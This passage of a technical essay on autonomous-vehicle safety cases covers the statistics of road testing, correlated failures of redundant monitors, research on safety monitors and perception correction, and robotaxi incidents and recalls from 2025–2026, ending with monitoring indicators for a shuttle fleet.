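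A good vehicle can fail this test. If its true rate were one failure in ten million hours, ten times better than the target, it would still have a 26% chance of at least one failure in the three million hours. The result also applies only to the software version that was tested, and few developers leave their software unchanged for 12 years.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, did this calculation for deaths. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A town shuttle service will never drive that far. The distance seemed out of reach in 2016, but Waymo (2026) has since reported 270 million autonomous miles. Those miles span many software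 versions, however, and would pass the test only if none had involved a death.

Testing over a set number of hazards is quicker than testing over a set number of hours. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider random testing feasible for failure rates down to about one in 10,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act). At 1,000 real hazards a month, the illustrative fleet would need 30 months to collect the 30,000 required. Littlewood and Rushby also require that test cases occur as often as they do in real operation, and that testers can tell whether the system responded correctly. Staged tests don't meet the first condition, and street recordings don't meet the second if the system's misses go unnoticed.

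### What simulation and component tests can replace

Component tests save time by splitting a rare event into more common ones. If a crash requires two failures that each happen once in 1,000 cases, engineers can bound each rate with about 3,000 trials instead of testing the combination three million times. But they have to measure the second rate in the rare cases where the first failure has already happened.

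Simulation can supply any number of such cases without putting anyone at risk. It also lets engineers run the same scene with and without the fallback, which no road test can do. However, a simulator cannot show how often children crouch by the kerb in a particular town, or how a real camera responds to a wet black coat, unless someone has measured these things and built them in. It also leaves out hazards that nobody thought of.

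*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) combines component rates in a model of a car that moves at random between eight states. Each state specifies whether the car is at a junction, whether it is travelling faster than 15 metres per second, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. The rates at which the car changes state come from recordings of human drivers. When a hazard appears, the car either detects it immediately or overlooks it for a short time. The simulation ends when the car has an accident or completes a set number of hours.

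Popov and colleagues varied the rates they could not measure. In one set of runs, perception was perfect but the driving policy, which includes any safety monitor, failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour while a hazard was present. The chance of an accident in 9,100 hours, just over a year of nonstop driving, was more than 3%. In another set, the policy could fail only after a late detection, and the car initially overlooked one hazard in 1,000. The chance of a serious accident was about 0.1%. They conclude that accident risk depends mainly on the policy's failure rate and that detection delays have a negligible effect.

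The conclusion about delays depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the runs that combined both kinds of failure, the model did not allow accidents during the delay. The average delays in the model range from 0.8 to 2.9 seconds. In that time the shuttle would travel 8 to 29 metres, compared with a stopping distance of 17.5 metres. Such a delay often amounts to a miss, so the shuttle's engineers should not rely on this result.

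The model is more useful for dividing an accident budget among components early in a design, or for estimating how a vehicle might perform in another country. Popov and colleagues point out that it cannot replace experience on the road. Once a fleet has driven enough to establish its accident rate precisely, counting accidents gives a narrower estimate than putting the same data into the model.

### A calculated failure rate for a robot arm

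Thumm and colleagues carried out a full calculation of this kind for a robot arm protected by SARA shield, which approves a movement only if the arm can stop without entering the regions a person might reach. Their formula is

PFH_D = checks per hour × P(F) × P(D | F)

F is a prediction failure, in which at least one of the person's joints leaves its predicted region. D is a dangerous failure, in which the arm touches the person during a movement the shield approved. If every joint stays inside its region, the arm can't touch the person during an approved movement, so D never happens without F.

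1. The shield checks the arm's movement every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour.
2. The calculation puts P(F) at 1.3%. Each prediction consists of 130 spheres, for 13 joints at 10 future moments. A joint is outside its sphere only 0.016% of the time, but one such miss among the 130 counts as a failure.
3. To estimate P(D | F), the researchers placed the failed predictions at random positions around a simulated robot 265 billion times. The arm touched the person in four of these trials. Allowing for chance, this gives an upper limit of about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹.

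The product is

900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour

The statistical confidence is 99.999%. Successive predictions share 49 of their 50 input poses, so Thumm and colleagues counted them as far fewer independent samples.

They ran the same calculation for three other ways of predicting where the person might be.

| Predicted regions | Median volume | Contacts in simulation | Upper bound on dangerous failures per hour |
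|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, any body part moves at up to 2 metres per second | 0.686 m³ | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one threshold for all joints and moments | 0.413 m³ | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Conformal, separate thresholds | 0.090 m³ | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Network's own uncertainty, no conformal step | 0.011 m³ | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

Without the conformal step, the bound is one dangerous failure in about 62 hours, roughly 17,000 times worse than with it. The network's uncertainty estimates were far too small, and improving the rest of the shield could not have compensated for that. The main method's regions are 7.6 times smaller than the standard model's, so the arm has to stop less often, but its failure bound is about six times higher. The single-threshold version has a lower bound than the standard model and smaller regions in the median case, but its largest regions are about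 twice as big, which would cause some long interruptions.

The result for the main method is only 5% below the limit for level d, and it relies on people rarely being in the robot's path. Prediction failures occur at a rate of 1.3%, or 11,700 an hour, but nearly all are harmless because the person is somewhere else. In the simulated workplace, a person is always within 10 metres of the robot but is in its path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. If the risk rises in proportion to that time, 2.5 minutes would be enough to exceed the limit. A worker who hands parts to the robot all day would be in its path for much longer.

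The 99.999% confidence covers sampling error but not the choice of test data. All the test movements came from one person in a public dataset. The researchers removed movements faster than the standard model allows, so the test contained no sudden grabs. The recorded person also didn't react to the robot, whereas a real worker might reach for the part the robot is holding.

Thumm and colleagues note that their bound applies only to their test distribution and to a single person, and that the conformal guarantee does not cover the earlier predictions that the system reuses when an input looks unfamiliar. They call the result necessary but not sufficient for level d. Their system has a single channel with no backup hardware, so it could not meet the standard's fault-tolerant categories on its own. In trials with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the operator reached it, which is reassuring,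 but the trials were too small to measure a rate as low as one failure in a million hours.

The shuttle's engineers can use the same formula with hazards in place of checks. The illustrative fleet meets 1,000 hazards in 20,000 hours, or 0.05 an hour. If the gate misses 1% of them and one miss in ten ends in a collision, the rate is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ collisions an hour, which is 50 times the target.

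### Multiplying two miss rates

A second check helps less if it tends to miss the same hazards as the first. Suppose the driving model misses one hazard in 1,000 and a separate monitor misses one in 100. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same hazard once in 100,000 cases. But if the monitor misses half of the hazards that the model misses, both miss the same hazard once in 2,000 cases, which is 50 times as often. With 1,000 hazards a month, both would miss a hazard about every two months instead of about once in eight years.

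The monitor's average miss rate is 1% in both cases, so testing the monitor alone would not reveal the difference. The difference can arise even if the model and monitor share no parts or software bugs, because some hazards are harder to detect than others. Suppose 1% of hazards are crouching children in dark clothes. The model misses 10% of these children and no other hazards, while the monitor misses 50% of them and about 0.5% of other hazards. The overall miss rates are then one in 1,000 for the model and about one in 100 for the monitor, as before. Even if the two fail independently on each crouching child, their joint miss rate across all hazards is 1% × 10% × 50%, or one in 2,000.

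Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula for two such channels, A and B:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A and θ_B are the chances that channels A and B fail on a given demand, and they vary with how difficult the demand is. The covariance is positive if the same demands are hard for both channels. In experiments, separately written programs have not failed independently, although a second program can still help a great deal. Airbus flight controls, for example, use differently designed software and had a very good service record when Littlewood and Rushby wrote. It is hard to know how much a second channel helps in a particular system.

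*Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, describes how some assessors informally add a safety margin to each channel's failure rate and then multiply the rates. In the shuttle example, doubling both miss rates gives a joint miss rate of one in 25,000, which is still more than twelve times too low.

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying is sound. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults at all. For a system like the second, engineers can estimate the probability that it contains any fault, instead of how often it fails. Having a fault is a permanent property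 of the design, so it doesn't become more likely on a difficult demand. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that if the simple system has a fault, it fails whenever the complex one does. The bound is then

P(both fail) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B has a fault)

C covers causes of failure common to both systems, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. With plausible values of 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for A and 10⁻² for B, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of that comes from C, so improving either system would at most halve the bound.

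This argument doesn't help with a learned monitor. Engineers already know that the monitor misses some hazards, so the probability that it has a fault is 1 and the bound is no better than for the driving model alone. The argument is better suited to a rule that brakes for any solid object within the shuttle's stopping distance, because engineers can check the rule's logic completely. But Littlewood and Rushby's idea of perfection covers the whole channel, including its sensors. If the lidar got no return from a black coat, the channel would not be perfect even if the rule contained no errors.

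The part that combines the channels can also keep them from working. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks on board held plenty of fuel. Both fuel-control computers had faults, and the one in charge could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level and could generate a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both control computers had failed completely. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. On the shuttle, any rule that lets the driving system overrule the monitor needs the same scrutiny as the monitor.

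A second channel that can trigger the fallback adds its own false alarms to those of the first, so Littlewood and Rushby include false alarms in the total risk, weighted by the harm they cause.

Engineers can measure the dependence directly by collecting hazards that the driving model missed and counting how many the monitor caught. If the monitor caught 29 out of 29, they could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of such hazards. The illustrative model misses only one hazard a month, so collecting 29 would take almost two and a half years.

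### A better driver can make the monitor less useful

Even a direct measurement goes out of date when developers retrain the driving model. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) studied this with a simulated car. A neural network drove the car, and a monitor without machine learning detected obstacles with lidar and applied the brakes. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. They recorded each drive up to the crash, if there was one, then replayed it with the monitor's braking enabled for the last two seconds.

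The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had the most training.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal traffic** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of those crashes the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
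| Share of those crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

In heavier traffic, the fifth version of the network crashed 26% less often than the second when each drove alone, but 18% more often when each drove with the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues explain that the network had learned to handle many of the situations the monitor was good at, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent. The monitor's software had not changed, and using a different sensor from the network's did not prevent the problem.

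If an engineer had tested the monitor with the second version of the network and assumed that it would prevent the same share of crashes with the fifth, they would have calculated 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all traffic conditions. The measured rate was 0.174, so the estimate would have been 39% too low. Terrosi and colleagues therefore call it "illusory" to test the network and monitor separately and multiply the results. They recommend testing the two together after every change to the network.

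The simulated car drove very badly, crashing every few kilometres, and a mature vehicle might behave differently. The small increase in normal traffic could also be due to chance. Terrosi and colleagues say their experiment shows that the effect is possible, not that it is common. Even so, that possibility means a safety case can't treat the monitor's performance as fixed. If the shuttle's developers train the network on thousands of pictures of crouching children, they should expect the gate's old miss rate to be wrong, even if the shuttle as a whole becomes safer.

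### Braking on the alarm

A monitor's detection rate does not show whether acting on its alarms prevents crashes. Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dual Stress* by replaying simulated collisions with the brakes on. Their alarm uses dual stress, a by-product of the vehicle's planner. Twenty times a second, the planner looks for the best-scoring movement that keeps a set distance from every obstacle. The solution also shows how much the score would improve if the planner could shorten each distance slightly. Dual stress is the sum of these improvements, weighted towards the near future. It rises when the vehicle is running out of ways to avoid an obstacle.

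Six pairs of scenes show that the stress signal responds to whether the neighbouring lane is open. In each pair, a car cut in front of the vehicle in exactly the same way, but the lane was open in one scene and blocked in the other. The stress signal stayed at zero when the lane was open and rose to about 14 when it was blocked, although a distance sensor would have given the same readings in both scenes.

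The main test put the vehicle in 2,000 new scenes with six cars crossing its path. Chahine and colleagues compared the stress alarm with a set of 15 detectors based on distance, speed and time to collision. They fixed all the thresholds beforehand, allowing each detector false alarms in at most 10% of harmless scenes. There were 309 collisions that braking could still have prevented after the first moment of the scene.

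| Which alarm came in time to brake | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Stress alarm only | 85 |
| Distance-based detectors only | 18 |
| Both | 128 |
| Neither | 78 |

The researchers then reran the 85 scenes in which only the stress alarm came in time, applying full braking from the moment of the alarm. This prevented 82 of the 85 collisions (96.5%).

Chahine and colleagues acknowledge that they have not run a matched control, in which the vehicle brakes just as hard at moments when there was no alarm. In crossing traffic, almost any change of speed changes when the vehicle reaches the crossing point. If braking at a random moment had prevented 75 of the 85 collisions, the alarm's timing would have contributed little. The result therefore shows that braking works in these scenes, but not how much the alarm adds.

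They also replayed only scenes that had ended in a collision, where braking could hardly make things worse. A full test would include the harmless scenes that set off false alarms, with traffic following behind, and count any new collisions. Terrosi and colleagues' study has the same gap, because its monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before a crash and so could never cause one.

In the 78 collisions with no timely warning, at least one alarm sounded, but typically about 0.05 seconds too late for braking to work. Delaying every measurement by 100 milliseconds raised the number of preventable collisions from 309 to 969. The test used a simulated one-tenth-scale car, other traffic that never changed speed, and no real perception, so a full-size shuttle with cameras could do much worse.

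### Correcting the perception instead of braking

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested a milder intervention. Their simulated car follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane, using neural networks to estimate its position and the distance ahead. A second network turns each estimate into a set of states the car might be in. The controller acts as though the most dangerous state in the set were the true one. For example, if the estimated gap is 20 metres but the set goes down to 14, the car drives as if the gap were 14.

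The researchers combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers to make 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With the learned perception, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios and crashed or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the car took on average only 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect perception.

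Miao and colleagues ran the same scenarios with and without the correction, a control that *Dual Stress* lacks for braking. But they chose bad weather to make the perception fail, so the 73% success rate applies only to their scenarios, and engineers can't multiply it by a crash rate from ordinary roads.

The method is proven to keep the car safe as long as the true state is always in the predicted set. On test data, the set contained the true state in 91.2% of cases. Miao and colleagues found that the true state had been outside the set in each of the 12 scenarios that the correction did not fix, so the proof did not apply to them.

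This may not fully explain the failures. Each drive involves many estimates, and the true state was outside the set in 8.8% of cases, so it probably left the set at times in the successful drives too. The controller also made a large difference. With the same perception and correction, one controller was safe in all 15 bad-weather scenarios, another in 12 and the third in 6. Controllers steer the car into different situations, and some may tolerate a wrong estimate better than others. Engineers who replaced the controller would have to repeat the test, even if they didn't change the perception or its correction.

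The correction did no harm in the nine scenarios that were already safe, but nine drives without a failure can only rule out a failure rate above about 28%. This figure comes from the same calculation that gives three million hours for a one-in-a-million bound.

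## Watching the fallback in service and revising the case

Tests before launch are too small to rule out many dangerous failures, and they cover only the situations someone thought to include. Once vehicles carry passengers, the operator can find out how often they fall back, how the fallbacks affect traffic and which hazards the gate misses. Robotaxi operators have had trouble with too much caution as well as too little.

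### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that their choice was safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams.

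Waymo's post does not give the number of cars that stopped, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company also withheld it in public remarks to a state regulator in January. Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Even at two minutes each, they add up to about 53 hours. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the city's transportation authority (SFCTA), refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. If that figure comes from the same data, the number of cars may be lower, because one car could stop several times.

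The stalled cars also disrupted emergency services. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two of the cars. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

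Each car may have acted sensibly, since asking for help at a confusing junction is reasonable and a 30-second wait does little harm. But many cars became unsure for the same reason at the same time, and they all depended on the same people for help.

### How a 30-second request becomes a 16-minute wait

As an illustration, suppose a service has 800 vehicles and 20 remote staff, who each take 30 seconds to handle a request. On an ordinary day, each vehicle asks for help once per hour of driving. The staff receive about 13 requests a minute and can handle 40, so about two-thirds of the staff are free at any moment. Then the power fails, and each vehicle needs help after every 3 minutes of driving.

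1. The staff can still answer only 40 requests a minute.
2. With 800 vehicles sharing those answers, each vehicle gets one every 800/40 = 20 minutes.
3. The vehicle spends 3 of those 20 minutes driving and half a minute getting its answer. It waits for the other 16.5 minutes.

At any moment, about 120 vehicles are moving and 680 are standing still. For N vehicles, c staff, a handling time t and a driving time d between requests, the average wait once all the staff are busy is

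wait = N × t / c − d − t

Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave a wait of 6.5 minutes, and eliminating the backlog would take about 115 people. Halving the number of vehicles on the road has the same effect as doubling the staff. Waymo eventually suspended its service, told its cars to park and returned them to their depots in waves.

The invented service's ratio of one remote worker for every 40 vehicles is close to a real one. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents advise the cars but do not drive them. About half are in the United States and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo gave these figures in answer to an inquiry by the Office of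 Senator Markey (2026) into remote assistance at seven companies. Markey then asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices. The ratio shows that enough staff for an ordinary day could be far too few in an outage, though it does not give the actual wait in San Francisco, because staff who normally help cars elsewhere may be able to help in a city with a power cut.

The order in which staff answer requests matters too. Smith, a legal scholar, noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If staff answer the car at the back first, it still can't move. Smith also suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected everything the staff proposed. Waymo attributes the jams to the backlog, but answering requests in a poor order could have made it worse.

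Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *COSAFE*, propose coordinating the vehicles at a junction. They point out that safeguards that act on each car separately can leave two cars waiting for each other indefinitely. A roadside computer receives the cars' planned paths, looks for conflicts and tells one car to go while another yields. In simulation, this reduced safety violations by about 88% on average. The computer needs a radio link and electricity, so it would need backup batteries to help in a power cut.

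Smith mainly criticizes what a car does while it waits for help. Under SAE's classification, a level 4 vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without a person, while a level 3 vehicle relies on someone to take over. Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in a live lane until help arrives, as a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. He wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. For the shuttle, this suggests a time limit on every request. If nobody answers within, say, 20 seconds, the shuttle should move to a safer stopping place it has already checked, provided its sensors still show a clear path.

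Driverless taxis also stopped in Wuhan, China, in 2026, but police blamed a system malfunction rather than uncertainty. The two kinds of stop look the same to other drivers but need different remedies. Better estimates or more remote staff can help when cars are unsure, while after a malfunction engineers have to find the fault and prevent it from stopping the whole fleet. The operator should therefore record the cause of every stop as well as its length.

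### Floods, roadworks and smoke

An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must describe it in a report to NHTSA. The reports are short and in the manufacturer's own words, but they often show whether the vehicle failed to detect the hazard, underestimated it, or responded too weakly.

Waymo's flood recall seems to involve too weak a response to a detected hazard. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). But the software may also have estimated too low a chance of deep water to justify stopping. Engineers need to change the stopping rule if that estimate was right, or improve the estimate if it was too low.

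Waymo responded on the same day by using weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, and later recalled 3,791 vehicles. The restrictions narrowed the operational design domain but did not correct how the cars behaved in water. NHTSA (2026) noted in a letter that the final remedy was still in development. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, so the first restrictions were apparently not enough.

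The construction-zone recall covers failures to detect a hazard and failures to give it enough weight. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) describes 13 entries into closed freeway areas. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo attributed this to failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The remedy addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

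Zoox's recall mainly concerns a failure of detection. On 20 June 2026, one of its empty robotaxis entered a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed out with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The company found no similar events and updated all 105 affected vehicles by 15 July. A week before the recall became public, the top US vehicle safety official described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

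Waymo's freeway problems returned in the autumn. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. An officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down, Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car running a traffic break weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back from a problem ahead. Waymo's car may have tracked the police vehicles accurately without recognising what their movements meant.

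California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day. Waymo then filed a recall for cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo attributed this to unusual circumstances and was still working on a remedy. It is unclear from that explanation whether the cars failed to detect the closures or underestimated the hazard. Continuing to drive after entering a closed lane suggests that the fallback was also too weak.

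A vehicle can also respond correctly at first and then resume driving too soon. Another Waymo recall in November followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped as instructed, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). When passing traffic hid the officer, the junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. The software should have kept the car stopped until the officer gave a new instruction, even when the officer was out of view.

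Waymo had already recalled cars for a similar mistake around school buses. The cars stopped for a bus with flashing red lights but drove on before the lights went out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the software update had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

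### Tesla's check on its own cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a camera-based driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. Its degradation detection system is supposed to notice when something such as glare impairs the cameras' view, and to warn the driver. The driver is the fallback, so a warning has to give them enough time to react.

NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. It had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal, by the time it published *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA also found other crashes in similar conditions where FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

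These are mostly detection failures. They may also be common-cause failures, since the same cameras have to see the car ahead and detect the glare that hides it.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash. The company's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents. Tesla also told NHTSA that it could not identify all crashes uniformly because of limits in its data and labelling, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

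On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. It appears to still be open as of December 2026, and no recall has followed.

### Crash statistics beside the incidents

Waymo's crash record looks much better than this list of incidents suggests. The company reports 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, according to Potter. In June it claimed a 13-fold reduction in crashes with serious or worse injuries over more than 170 million miles, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (2026). Both comparisons are the company's own, but they cover long distances and show large differences, so they are good evidence that the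 service as a whole causes fewer injuries than human drivers would.

Other figures sound worse because they leave out distance. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes in California by 19 November, or 94%. A company with most of the vehicles could have most of the crashes even if it were the safest. The count also doesn't show who was at fault or how severe the crashes were. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that crashes involving Waymo in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per million miles has been falling. Both can be true if the distance driven more than tripled.

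A low crash rate does not show that the fallback works, because the car may meet few situations that need it. Crash rates also leave out some harms, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. Freeway construction zones, moreover, make up a tiny part of the driving. In February, Waymo reported that its fleet was driving four million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet drove about 22 million miles between the first and last of the 13 entries in spring, or 1.7 million miles per entry, though the rate of entries per freeway mile must have been higher. Even if these entries were very dangerous, they would barely affect the fleet's average crash rate.

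The November recall filing covers 11 incidents in closed lanes, none of which caused a collision or injury, according to AutoSpies. This is weak evidence that such incidents are safe, because even if 20% of them injured someone, there would still be a 9% chance of seeing no injuries in 11. Road workers are close to moving cars and have little protection, so the operator can't wait for crash data to show how dangerous these incidents are.

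Incidents don't show whether robotaxis enter construction zones more often than human drivers do, and people are more likely to film a robotaxi that does. But a single incident can reveal a hazard that the software handles wrongly, and a repeat after an update is evidence that the fix was incomplete. California's regulator restricted Waymo's freeway driving because its robotaxis had repeatedly entered places where people were working, despite earlier corrections. The regulator did not have to dispute Waymo's crash record to do this.

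### Four indicators for the shuttle

The shuttle's operator needs metrics that change before anyone gets hurt. The table uses gate A, which catches 99% of the illustrative hazards and falls back for 10% of harmless objects. It assumes the fleet drives 400,000 km a month and one fallback in 100 ends in a one-minute stop in a live lane.

| Indicator | Expected value | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
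| Fallbacks per 1,000 km | 27 | A rise may come from a dirty camera or new street furniture. A fall may mean that the network has improved or that it no longer recognises some hazards. |
| Share of fallbacks that were needless | 91% | A fall may mean a better signal or more real hazards on the streets. |
| Misses found in review | Up to 10 a month | A rise may mean more misses or more thorough reviewers. |
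| Time stopped in live lanes | 109 minutes a month | A rise may mean slow remote help, a fault or a poor choice of fallback. |

A needless share of 91% is normal for gate A when hazards are this rare. The operator should look for changes from the expected value and break down each indicator by road, weather, time of day and software version. For time in live lanes, the operator should also record the longest stop and the largest number of vehicles stopped at once, because a monthly total could hide a day like 20 December.

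Misses are the hardest to count because most go unnoticed. Gate A lets the shuttle continue past about 89,110 objects a month, of which 10 are missed hazards. Reviewers would have to examine a random sample of about 23,000 of these objects to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed hazard.

They can find more by looking where misses are likely. As the shuttle gets closer, its sensors often get a better view, so software can pick out objects that the network later classified as people. Reviewers can also check late braking, complaints from the public and scores just below the threshold. But this search won't find a child whom the network misclassified from every angle, so they need a random sample of the remaining objects as well. Each miss they find then counts in proportion to how unlikely they were to review it:

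estimated misses = Σ 1 / (chance that reviewers would examine this object)

Suppose reviewers examine all of the 1,810 most suspicious objects and a random one in 50 of the other 87,300. If they find seven misses in the suspicious group and one in the random sample, the estimate is 7 + 50 = 57 misses, or nearly 6% of hazards. If they find none in the random sample, up to about 150 of those 87,300 objects could still be misses, at 95% confidence. After a year with none in the random samples, that limit falls to 12 or 13 a month. The reviews therefore can't confirm a 1% miss rate within a month, though they can reveal a serious problem much sooner.

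### After a model update

Retraining the network changes its scores, so the old threshold may no longer give the same miss rate. Suppose the engineers set the threshold at 0.30, the tenth-lowest score among 999 recorded hazards. The retrained network separates hazards from litter better but gives lower scores overall, and 40 of the same hazards now score below 0.30. Keeping the old threshold would raise the miss rate from about 1% to about 4%.

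They can handle an update in these steps:

1. Fix the new software version and list what has changed, including sensors, maps and the rules for remote staff.
2. Score a set of recorded hazards that played no part in training the new network or choosing between versions, and set a new threshold.
3. Run the new version in the background while the old one drives, and review the cases where they disagree.
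4. Test the driving model, gate and fallback together, since, as Terrosi and colleagues found, retraining the driver can make an unchanged monitor less useful.
5. Release the update to a few shuttles in easy conditions, then widen its use if the indicators stay within their limits.
6. Update the safety case, and mark which evidence applies to the new version.

The supply of fresh hazards limits how often engineers can do this. They want to train on every child the system missed, but a hazard used for training can't provide an independent check on the result. They can randomly divide new hazards between training and calibration as they arrive, but should keep all images of one encounter in the same group. If they repeatedly use the same calibration set to pick the best of many versions, they will tend to pick one that happens to do well on that set, so they need to replace the set regularly.

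Running the new version in the background can't show how other road users would react to it, so that evidence has to come from simulation and the first shuttles to use the update.

### When to withdraw from a road

Fallback rates are high enough for ordinary statistics, but for rare and serious events the operator needs limits that a very small number of cases can trigger. Suppose the safety case claims that shuttles will enter a closed work area at most once a year. The expected number in a month is then λ = 1/12, and if the events are independent, the chance of two or more is

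1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) ≈ 0.3%

Two in a month would therefore be strong evidence against the claim, and the operator should take the shuttles off roads with work areas until it understands what went wrong. Eight of the closed-lane incidents in Waymo's November recall happened between 1 October and 6 November. A limit of two would probably have stopped freeway service before three cars entered the closure near Burlingame.

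However, the events are often not independent. Five of Waymo's April entries happened on one day and seven of its May entries on another. The operator might count several cars in one work area as a single event in its statistics, but for safety it should block that road on every shuttle's map immediately after the first car enters.

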